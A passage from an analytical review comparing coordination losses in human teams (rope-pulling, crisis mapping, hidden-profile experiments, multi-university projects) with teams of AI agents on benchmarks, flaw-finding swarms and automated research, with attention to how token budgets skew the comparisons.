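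This is because a reference can pull the average below zero only if more than half of the papers that cite the new work also cite that reference. Sixty papers cite the invented paper above, so a reference with only ten citations can't contribute less than (60 − 2 × 10) / 60 = 0.67. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the average depends mostly on the obscure ones. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were still more likely than solo authors to write strongly developing work. That doesn't rule out teams also being more likely to write strongly disruptive work, since the same group can be more common at both ends of a scale.

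Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative. It is small in the careful within-author comparisons, and neither side measures coordination. The sodium paper built on earlier work and still led to a Nobel Prize, so a low disruption score doesn't necessarily mean that a team wasted effort.

### Hierarchy, distance and separate employers

Teams of the same size can divide their work very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 statements in which authors say who did what. They classed activities such as conceiving, designing and writing as leadership, and calculated the share of each team that took part in any of them. A model trained on these statements estimated this share for 16.4 million other papers. The correlation between its estimates and the true values was 0.66.

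Flat teams, in which most members lead, wrote more papers that combined unusual topics. Their papers had more influence after twenty years, while papers from hierarchical teams collected more citations in the first ten. Xu and colleagues also counted the papers each author published in the same year. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, and supporting members published less. These patterns held when the same person moved between teams. The share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

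This matters for copies because most harnesses have one lead agent direct workers who carry out its plan. If the human pattern applies, such a team would be better at finishing known tasks than at finding new ones. But flat human teams may benefit partly because several differently trained people shape the idea, and ten copies with equal authority would bring much less of that variety.

Distance also changes the division of labour. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero was 28% for teams in one place and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Adjusting for field, period, team size and individual authors removed most of that gap, leaving 20.4% against 19.5%. For patents,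 the adjusted figures were 58.2% and 56.5%.

The evidence on roles doesn't depend on the disputed index. When the same scientist switched from a local team to a remote one, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance of performing experiments barely changed. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of putting half-formed ideas into words, which makes them easiest to exchange face to face. Agents work through messages and files, so they are in roughly the position of remote colleagues, but with the advantage that the weights they share already contain much of what is hard to put into words.

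The most direct evidence of coordination loss comes from research projects involving several universities. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler (2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work, and this statistically accounted for their reporting fewer results.

Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, examined 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities produced the highest-impact work when they included a top university. This need not conflict with Cummings and Kiesler's finding, because a database of papers contains only projects that led to a paper, while Cummings and Kiesler started from a list of grants and could also see projects that had achieved little. Copies of an AI model run by one laboratory have no separate employers or teaching timetables,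 but someone still has to build the coordination into their harness.

### Who works with whom

People choose their collaborators and problems, which can bias the record in either direction. Large teams can look slow because researchers recruit help when they get stuck on hard problems, and collaboration can look productive because researchers who publish a lot attract co-authors. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds evidence that productivity leads to collaboration more than the reverse. It samples scientists selected for strong performance and counts papers without weighing their importance, so the pattern may differ for the most influential research.

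Comparing the same author's papers across team sizes removes lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not differences between problems. A physicist may write a theory paper alone and join a thousand others to run a particle detector, and no database can show how well one person would have run the detector alone. Authorship is also a poor measure of who did the work, because some authors contribute only a comment or a sample, while some technicians who work for months are never listed. Only experiments that assign people to groups at random can separate the effect of working together from choices about which problems to work on and whom to list as an author.

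### Estimates of λ for people

Estimates of λ, the exponent that converts the number of researchers into effective research, come mostly from data on patents and economic growth. In a 1993 paper on patents and research spending, the economist Samuel Kortum cited estimates between 0.1 and 0.6 for the corresponding exponent. At those values, doubling a research budget would raise the number of patents by 7% to 52%. These estimates only roughly approximate λ, because a larger budget may pay for higher salaries instead of more people, and companies keep many inventions secret.

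Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their main calculations assume that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (a λ of 1) and attribute the fall in research productivity to ideas becoming harder to find, so the increase is not a measure of coordination loss.

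Long-run growth can't distinguish the two explanations. In Jones's model, if growth is steady,

growth rate of knowledge = λ × growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ)

where φ captures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and knowledge by 1%, so λ / (1 − φ) must be one third. That fits a λ of 1 and a φ of −2, with no duplication and ideas that rapidly get harder to find. It fits a λ of 0.5 and a φ of −0.5 equally well, with a lot of duplication and a gentler rise in difficulty. A sudden jump in the number of researchers would help to separate them, because duplication starts at once, while ideas get harder to find only as knowledge accumulates.

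The range that remains is very wide:

| λ | Where the value comes from | Gain from ten times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lowest patent estimate cited by Kortum | 1.3 times |
| 0.6 | Highest patent estimate cited by Kortum | 4 times |
| 1 | Assumption in Bloom and colleagues' main calculations | 10 times |

Ord estimates a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for AI agents, well inside this range. Copies would therefore do better than people if the human λ is 0.3 and worse if it is 0.9.

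### The burden of knowledge

People form teams partly because no one can learn enough alone. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, and narrow specialists need each other. In US patent data, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. A larger supply of potential partners explains little of the growth in teams. When a field of science or engineering has twice as many researchers, its teams are only about 2% larger.

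Copies carry much less of this burden. Each one starts with knowledge of chemistry, statistics and law that no person could acquire in a lifetime, so a single agent can attempt work that would otherwise take several specialists. That may help it combine ideas in unusual ways. Wu and colleagues found that papers drew on more surprising mixtures of journals as teams grew to eight or ten members, but more conventional mixtures as teams grew beyond that. They concluded that a paper is more likely to combine distant ideas when a few people know both than when the knowledge is spread across a large team.

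Team efficiency is also hard to compare because copies share the same knowledge, so a second copy adds less than a second specialist. Suppose a chemist and a statistician each solve one problem a month alone, but four a month together. Their team efficiency, which is their output together divided by their total output when working separately, is 200%. A copy that knows both subjects might solve four a month alone, and two copies might solve six together instead of the eight they would solve separately. Their efficiency is 75%, even though they may communicate perfectly well. The human team scores higher mainly because each member can solve so few problems alone.

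Limited context brings back some of the burden. Training gives a copy general knowledge, but it doesn't include last week's failed experiments, a laboratory's unpublished data or the layout of a new code base. If a research paper takes up 15,000 tokens, a context of one million tokens has room for about 66 papers, with nothing left for code or notes. A project with 600 relevant documents would need nine or ten agents to hold them all at once, and each agent would become a specialist in its own share. An agent can acquire a specialism in minutes, where a person might need years, and can switch to another just as quickly. But during the project, an agent, like a human specialist, may not know that a colleague has a fact it needs.

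## Experiments on human groups

Experiments that randomly assign people to work alone or with others can isolate the causes of lost performance in teams, although the tasks are far simpler than research. Some of these causes, such as the temptation to let others do the work, may not apply to copies of an AI model.

### Slack effort and poor timing

The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pull on a rope alone and together. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes his long-lost original report in detail. Psychologists knew his results from a 1927 summary. Pairs pulled with 93% of the force their members produced separately, groups of three with 85% and groups of eight with 49%. These percentages are team efficiencies. Eight people pulled about as hard as four would have without losses, which corresponds to a λ of 0.66.

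The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the missing output process loss:

process loss = potential productivity − actual productivity

Potential productivity depends on what the task demands and what the members can do. In rope pulling, it is the sum of the members' individual pulls. Steiner argued that a group may fall short of its potential because members coordinate badly, for instance by pulling at slightly different moments, or because they don't try as hard. He attributed Ringelmann's result mainly to poor coordination.

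To separate the two, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues ran two studies, reported in *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974). In the first, male students in 17 groups of six pulled on a rope attached to an electronic gauge, alone and in every group size up to six. In the second, 36 students pulled blindfolded, each believing that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were the researchers' assistants, who only swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion.

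| Group size | Groups really pulling together | One person who believes others are pulling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 6 | 78% | 86% |

Students who thought they were pulling in a group of six pulled 14% less hard than when they knew they were alone. Bad timing can't explain this, because nobody else was pulling. If members of the real groups reduced their effort by the same amount, poor coordination reduced the pull of groups of six by only about another 9%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different procedures. Fatigue is unlikely to explain either result, because the students had similar rests and pulled in random order.

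Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many hands make light the work*, found that people also tried less hard when they clapped and shouted in groups, which added to the losses from poor coordination. They named this drop in effort social loafing. Ingham and colleagues suggested that people feel less responsible in a group, or realise that no one can measure their individual effort.

Copies of a model have no physical effort to save, and a harness can record everything each agent does. But an agent's effort depends on its training and instructions, so it might check its work less carefully after reading that a colleague will check it too. Researchers could easily adapt the blindfold experiment to test this by giving the same task to agents that believe they are alone and to agents falsely told they have five teammates, then comparing how many tests each agent runs. Copies don't get tired,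 but they can become less accurate during a long session because of context rot. An agent can then be restarted with a fresh context and good notes, while replacing a tired person requires a new recruit.

### Teams against the same number of people working apart

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, tested teams on crisis mapping, in which volunteers turn social media posts about a disaster into a map of the damage. Unlike rope pulling, where everyone does the same job, crisis mapping has several parts. The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1 to 32 members. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 posts about a typhoon that hit the Philippines in 2012. Members had to discard irrelevant posts, describe and locate each case of damage, and check the reports already on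 the map.

Members of the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent about half as much time classifying events and correspondingly more discarding posts, which often took a single click. Mao and colleagues regard this shift to easier work as a new form of loafing, but it may partly have been a sensible division of labour. The drop in effort is harder to justify, because everyone knew their pay depended on their own activity as well as the team's result.

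The larger teams produced better maps, even though many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. The largest did about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the same typhoon in 2012. That group had between 18 and 32 active members and worked for twelve hours.

To test whether working together helped, Mao and colleagues also pooled the reports of people who had worked alone, forming what psychologists call nominal groups. They scored each map from 0 to 1 using F₁, which is high only if a map includes most of the real events and few false ones. Small teams generally scored lower than pools of the same size. But the pools' scores peaked at around eight people and then fell. Teams of 16 or 32 averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for pools of at least 16.

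Large pools did badly because each extra person added errors as well as discoveries. For example, if there are 49 real events, and 16 people working separately find 40 of them but also file 120 false reports, their pooled map scores 0.38. A team that finds only 25 events but files 15 false reports scores 0.56. Teams could correct mistakes because members saw each other's reports.

However, the pools had no editor, and one person spending an hour removing contradictions might have closed much of the gap. Evidence on large teams is also limited, since there were only four teams of 16 and four of 32. Only 18 people worked alone for the full hour, so no pool was as large as the biggest teams, though the downward trend suggests that a pool of 32 would have done even worse.

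The large teams' advantage was less duplication and better error correction on a single job. The people in a pool had all mapped the same typhoon, so they often repeated each other's work. Sixteen people mapping different disasters would have produced sixteen maps, so the result doesn't mean that team efficiency was above 100%.

Copies that can't see each other's results would duplicate work too. Contradictory reports might be less common, since copies tend to read an ambiguous post the same way, but a mistake they all make would go uncorrected. People misunderstand each other partly because they have learned different vocabularies. Copies have learned the same one, but they can still misunderstand vague instructions. The copies of Gemini that planned to round the same function's output differently had identical training.

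### Beating the best member

Whether a team does better than its best member depends on the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had people work alone or in groups of three to assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students out of adjacent rooms. Adding students, rooms and rules made the problem more complex without changing the type of problem.

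On complex problems but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. Efficiency here means the quality of the solution relative to the time it took, which is different from team efficiency. The Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform…*, a summary of the work, reports that the groups' solutions became worse as problems became more complex, but their gain in speed more than made up for this. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that teams did almost as well as the best individual and finished much sooner. They produced more candidate solutions and explored a wider range of them.

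A group can outperform its best member and still have large coordination losses. Suppose three people solve six, five and four complex problems an hour working alone, and seven an hour working together. The group is faster than its best member, but the three would have solved fifteen an hour separately, so their team efficiency is only 47%.

As part of the same project, *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay et al., 2023) compared 196 groups of three to find what makes one group better than another. The members had already taken tests of skill and of reading other people's emotions. Their average skill predicted results better than all the other factors combined, including diversity of skill and of problem-solving style. If a team of copies does well, the main reason may therefore be the model's skill. Groups that talked more took longer,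 and any improvement in their solutions didn't make up for the lost time. Groups whose members took turns were considerably faster, and a harness can enforce turn-taking among copies with a few lines of code.

The effect of complexity has not appeared in every experiment. In *Better together*, which also used room assignment, groups outperformed individuals on the simpler problems instead. *The Task Space* reports a broader experiment in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The results varied widely, so there is no single human figure that a team of copies has to beat, and a result on one task may be a poor guide to results on another.

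### Facts that only one member knows

Researchers often form a team because each member knows something the others don't, but this helps only if they share it. The standard test of whether groups share what they know is the hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts known to individual members alone.

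An example from Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, has three people choosing between options A and B. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing:

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| First member knows | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second member knows | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Third member knows | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
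| Whole group knows | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each of the three members knows three facts that favor A and four that favor B, so they all start out preferring B. If they shared everything, they would see that seven facts favor A and four favor B.

An ordinary discussion may not bring out every fact, because all three people can mention a shared fact but only one person can mention an unshared fact. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A shared fact then has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), and an unshared fact only 30%. On average, the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. If each person's chance is 50%, the group hears 3.5 for B and 3.9 for A. A fuller discussion therefore helps even if no one tries to find unshared facts.

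In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. Some groups read the complete profiles. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones, while the descriptions of B, or of both B and C, left out most of the bad points. At least one member of each group still saw each fact. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

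Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered facts. Where the descriptions favoured B, discussion raised B's support from 61% to 75% of members. Afterwards, members of the groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but not significantly more of its faults. The few of these groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who preferred it from the start.

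The pattern has held up over decades of replication. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod meta-analysed 65 hidden profile studies. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of unique facts that groups brought up correlated with the quality of their decisions at 0.56, a large effect. The share of discussion devoted to unique facts correlated more weakly with quality, at 0.25. The two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in quality (the squares of the correlations). These correlations don't prove that more sharing would have improved the decisions, since abler groups may both share more and choose better.

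Sharing information isn't enough if people have already made up their minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave individuals partial information and then the record of a discussion that included every fact. Participants still rarely found the right answer, because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their first impression. Knowing what others prefer makes this worse. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% did when they exchanged preferences first.

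Status also discourages people from sharing facts that the rest of the group doesn't know. An article from the National Communication Association explains that colleagues can confirm a fact they already know, so members who repeat shared facts seem more competent and gain influence. A member who raises an unfamiliar fact gets a cooler response and may not mention it again.

### Hidden profiles and copies

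An agent has no career to protect, but it may still trust a claim more after several others repeat it, or defer to an agent that its instructions identify as the lead. Agents may also share too little information, which is a more obvious risk. They can post all their notes in seconds, which would solve the three-person example above. On a long project, however, their limited context forces them to choose what to pass on, and an agent can't always tell which of its facts the others lack. Researchers have since given hidden profiles to teams of agents.

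*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all group members had the same preferences and earned money for choosing well. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. This weakens the argument that copies of a model would coordinate well because they share a goal.

Copies may be at a disadvantage when they all start with the same wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups did poorly when all members initially favoured the same inferior candidate, and dissent improved their decisions. Stasser and Titus had seen no such benefit when they split members' support between two wrong candidates. Copies are more likely than people with different backgrounds to form the same first impression of the same evidence.

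A harness could counter this more reliably than a manager, by withholding every agent's verdict until all of them have posted their facts or by showing who has read which documents. Nicholson and colleagues list greater openness about who knows what as one of the measures that improved both sharing and decisions in human groups. Assigning each member a different candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts but did not lead to better choices, so telling copies to disagree may not be enough.

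### Strangers and short tasks

The rope pulls lasted at most six seconds, the room problems up to ten minutes, and the mapping task an hour. None of the tasks required participants to choose a research question or spend months on an approach that might fail. The participants were mostly students or online workers who didn't know each other. Ingham and colleagues wondered whether an experienced rowing crew would have shown a smaller loss in performance.

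Knowing each other seems to help group members when they hold different facts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had all the evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member held unique clues. Laboratory colleagues, who know each other and hold different facts, may therefore lose less than the hidden profile results suggest. Experience doesn't remove the tendency to dwell on common knowledge, though. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons found that senior business executives who had gathered their own information mentioned facts they all knew more than facts known to only some or one of them.

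Short experiments could also understate how much real research teams lose to coordination, because they leave out training newcomers, handing over work when someone leaves and merging results that took months to produce. A newly started team of agents is more like the groups of strangers in these experiments than like an established laboratory, because its members have no memory of working together. Agents that lose less to coordination than strangers do in an hour-long experiment might still lose more than scientists who have worked together for years.

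## Experiments at equal budget: coordinated agents against agents working alone

In the crisis-mapping experiment, teams and pools of separate workers each had one hour. Tests of AI agents can match effort more exactly because a harness can count every token, but many give the team a larger budget than the single agent. Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent it outscored. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites another Anthropic figure, that the team used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. If both figures hold, a single research agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat.

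A larger budget helps a single agent too. On one task in *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, a single copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.19 and a swarm led by the same model scored 40.50. When the single agent could keep revising its answer until it cost as much as the swarm, its score rose to 31.25, so the bigger budget explained about a third of the swarm's lead. At equal cost, the swarm still won on three of the four tasks in this comparison.

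A tie at equal budget is a good result for the team. If ten agents with 100,000 tokens each do as well as one agent with a million, the ten working in parallel have counted as ten full workers (a λ of 1), and they may have finished in a tenth of the time. But a tie doesn't imply a team efficiency of 100%. Team efficiency compares the team with its members working on separate problems, whereas the single agent here spends its whole budget on one problem and may run out of ideas.

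### Five arrangements and six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts and tools the same. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. All nine models took four of the benchmarks and eight took the other two, which makes 52 pairings of model and benchmark. Each pairing ran in five arrangements, for 260 configurations in all:

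- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task in one context.
- **Independent:** three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent gives parts of the task to three others, then checks and combines their results, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate over three rounds and settle on an answer.
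- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
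| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so on financial questions the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a centralised team. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the change was −0.3%.

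Financial questions divide easily. One agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third can work out how operations will change, while a single agent must do these one at a time. The Minecraft tasks offer little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Amdahl's law would predict no gain from such a team, and the overhead of sending messages made it do worse than the single agent.

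Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Finance Agent scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so complexity can't explain why teams did so well on the first and so badly on the second. The scores would also be a poor guide to new tasks, because they partly reflect how much performance the teams lost.

The budgets may not have been as equal as the design intended. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the reasoning budget, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. But their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, and hybrid teams nearly five times as many. The three workers in a centralised team could also take up to 45 steps per task between them, while a single agent could take at most ten. Perhaps the researchers matched reasoning tokens but didn't count messages. If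 so, the teams' losses count more heavily against them, because they used more tokens, and some of their gain on financial questions came from doing more work.

Two other tests from September 2026 controlled for cost and had different results. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent made the same number of calls to the model. The team scored 0.015 higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 80% of the time. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied. *EULER* (2026) describes a system for solving mathematical problems. At matched cost, three models working alone averaged 8.9, 9.8 and 10.2 verified results, a team of copies of one model averaged 11.1, and a team of different models averaged 12.8. The team of copies beat the best single model by about 9%, and the mixed team beat the team of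 copies by about 15%.

### When one agent is already good

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. They derived this threshold from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form:

benefit of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit of adding agents falls to zero when P is 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. More agents should help below that rate but do harm above it, where there is less left to improve and coordination still adds overhead.

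Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, but each pairing used only 20 tasks, so a single task could shift a success rate by five percentage points. The averages in the table also include exceptions to the threshold. Decentralised teams gained slightly on office work, although single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams lost badly on Terminal-Bench, although single agents were well below the threshold.

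The position of the threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the benefit could reach zero anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

A more serious problem is that results from the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 configurations provide much less evidence than 260 separate experiments. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term, on which the whole saturation effect depends, rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the separate term for the single agent's success rate remained significant. But that term has a positive coefficient, and it mostly means that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

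*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, fairly describes the threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Teams could still be useful for research as models improve, because once a stronger model passes 45% on today's benchmarks, researchers will give it harder problems, on which one agent will again usually fail.

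Kim and colleagues' results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the closest of the six benchmarks to a literature search, support this. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models gained far more than the older models had on average, and all three models reached similar rates.

### What the regression explains

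The full regression has 20 parameters, including measures of how much the agents talked, how often they repeated each other's work and how efficiently they used their turns. On results that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained about 36% (R² = 0.360). The coordination measures therefore added almost nothing to the prediction, partly because Kim and colleagues used a single value of each measure for each arrangement, whatever the task.

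The regression is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the regression, and none of the six requires agents to discover anything new. For each of the three newer models, it ranked the hybrid team first, but another arrangement did better. It predicted a 56% success rate for the hybrid teams, which reached only 39% to 44%.

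*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises, for Google Research, an earlier version of the research that covered only 180 configurations and four benchmarks. In that version, the disadvantage of coordination appeared to grow steeply with the number of tools a task involved. After Kim and colleagues added the two programming benchmarks, this effect shrank to a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Figures quoted from the earlier version may therefore differ from those given here.

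### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues use the tokens in each run's records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they call error amplification. They put it at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. The first figure doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

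The figure for centralised teams is probably low because their lead agent compares the workers' results before combining them. The independent arrangement passes on every mistake by design, so a team of independent agents that took a vote might have done much better. Amplification by itself did not significantly predict success. It appeared to do more harm on tasks where single agents were strong, and this effect remained significant in the stricter analysis (p = 0.030).

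Teams also reduced some kinds of error and introduced others. Single agents forgot or ignored something established earlier at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, and adding a lead agent reduced this to 8.3%. Misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks, which a single agent can't have, occurred at rates of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication.

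### Searching software for flaws

Looking for security flaws in software should suit a team, since agents can examine different parts of the code without waiting for each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which of the flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that it had assigned to particular sections of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview:

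| | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens, or three times as many per token. But Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the swarm's findings were outside the core. It found roughly 133 flaws inside the core, or five per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis. This rate somewhat understates the swarm's efficiency, because its 27 million tokens include those it spent outside the core.

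The freedom to choose where to look may therefore have helped the swarm as much as coordination did. A third group of 45 agents, free to search anywhere but without a forum, could separate the two effects. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which is some evidence that the forum helped. The choice of model also made a large difference. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

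Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods complement each other. But the overlap could not have exceeded 21, the number of flaws the independent agents found. The swarm found 57% of those and missed nine. If the two searches were unrelated, this would suggest that the swarm had found a little over half of all the flaws in the core code. The true share is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to notice the same things.

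### Equal experiments, unequal tokens

Experiments take more resources than thinking in much of science, so Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, gave a team and a single agent the same computer time for experiments and did not limit their tokens. The team had nine agents and no permanent leader. Three analysts proposed experiments and the other six agents ran them. The team criticised proposals on a forum before running them, kept a shared record of failures and regrouped when progress stalled. The single agent ran a program called Autoresearch, and both sides used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

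The team and the single agent competed on BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical tasks such as predicting whether a drug will reach the brain. The benchmark scores each result by its percentile among public submissions by people. The team averaged 74.40% and the single agent 66.07%. The team's tokens cost about $3,985, compared with $910 for the single agent, so their token budgets were far from equal.

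The team's lead also comes almost entirely from three drug-discovery tasks. Across all 24 tasks, the team ranked higher than the single agent on seven, lower on three and level on fourteen. On a short leaderboard, a small difference in accuracy can change a result's ranking a lot. On one of the three drug-discovery tasks, predicting whether a drug will block a channel important to heart rhythm, the team's accuracy score of 0.867 put it in the 86th percentile, while the single agent's 0.800 put it in the 14th. The team's lead on that task looks real, because the team scored at least 0.830 in each of three runs.

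Gao and colleagues also had the team and the single agent each improve the training of a small language model. They measured success in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The single agent caught up with more experiments, reaching 0.9773 after 83, compared with the team's 0.9777 after 71. That gap is smaller than the spread across three runs of the team, which ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795.

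When both sides then started from the team's best program, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The single agent found none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its next improvement. This is the clearest sign in these results that a team can keep improving where a single agent gets stuck, but each side had only one run, and the starting program was the team's own work.

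Gao and colleagues also ran six agents separately on the language-model task, with no forum or shared records. Within their first two experiments, five of the six had found the same improvement. Duplicate experiments used about a third of the budget, and the agents could not combine the different improvements they found later. With 50 experiments split among the six, the best agent reached 0.9833, while a single agent that ran all 50 did better, reaching 0.9790. On this task, then, running several copies was worthwhile only when they shared records.

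The physicists' swarm in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) also outperformed isolated agents that had the same instructions, quota and tools. The agents were searching for better versions of an exotic state of matter, and the swarm did better because its agents explored more widely, combined ideas and built on each other's findings. In a run with 48 searching agents, nine set a new record at some point, but only three found a result at least half as good as the swarm's best. Most agents contributed to the result indirectly or not at all.

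### Evidence scattered across disciplines

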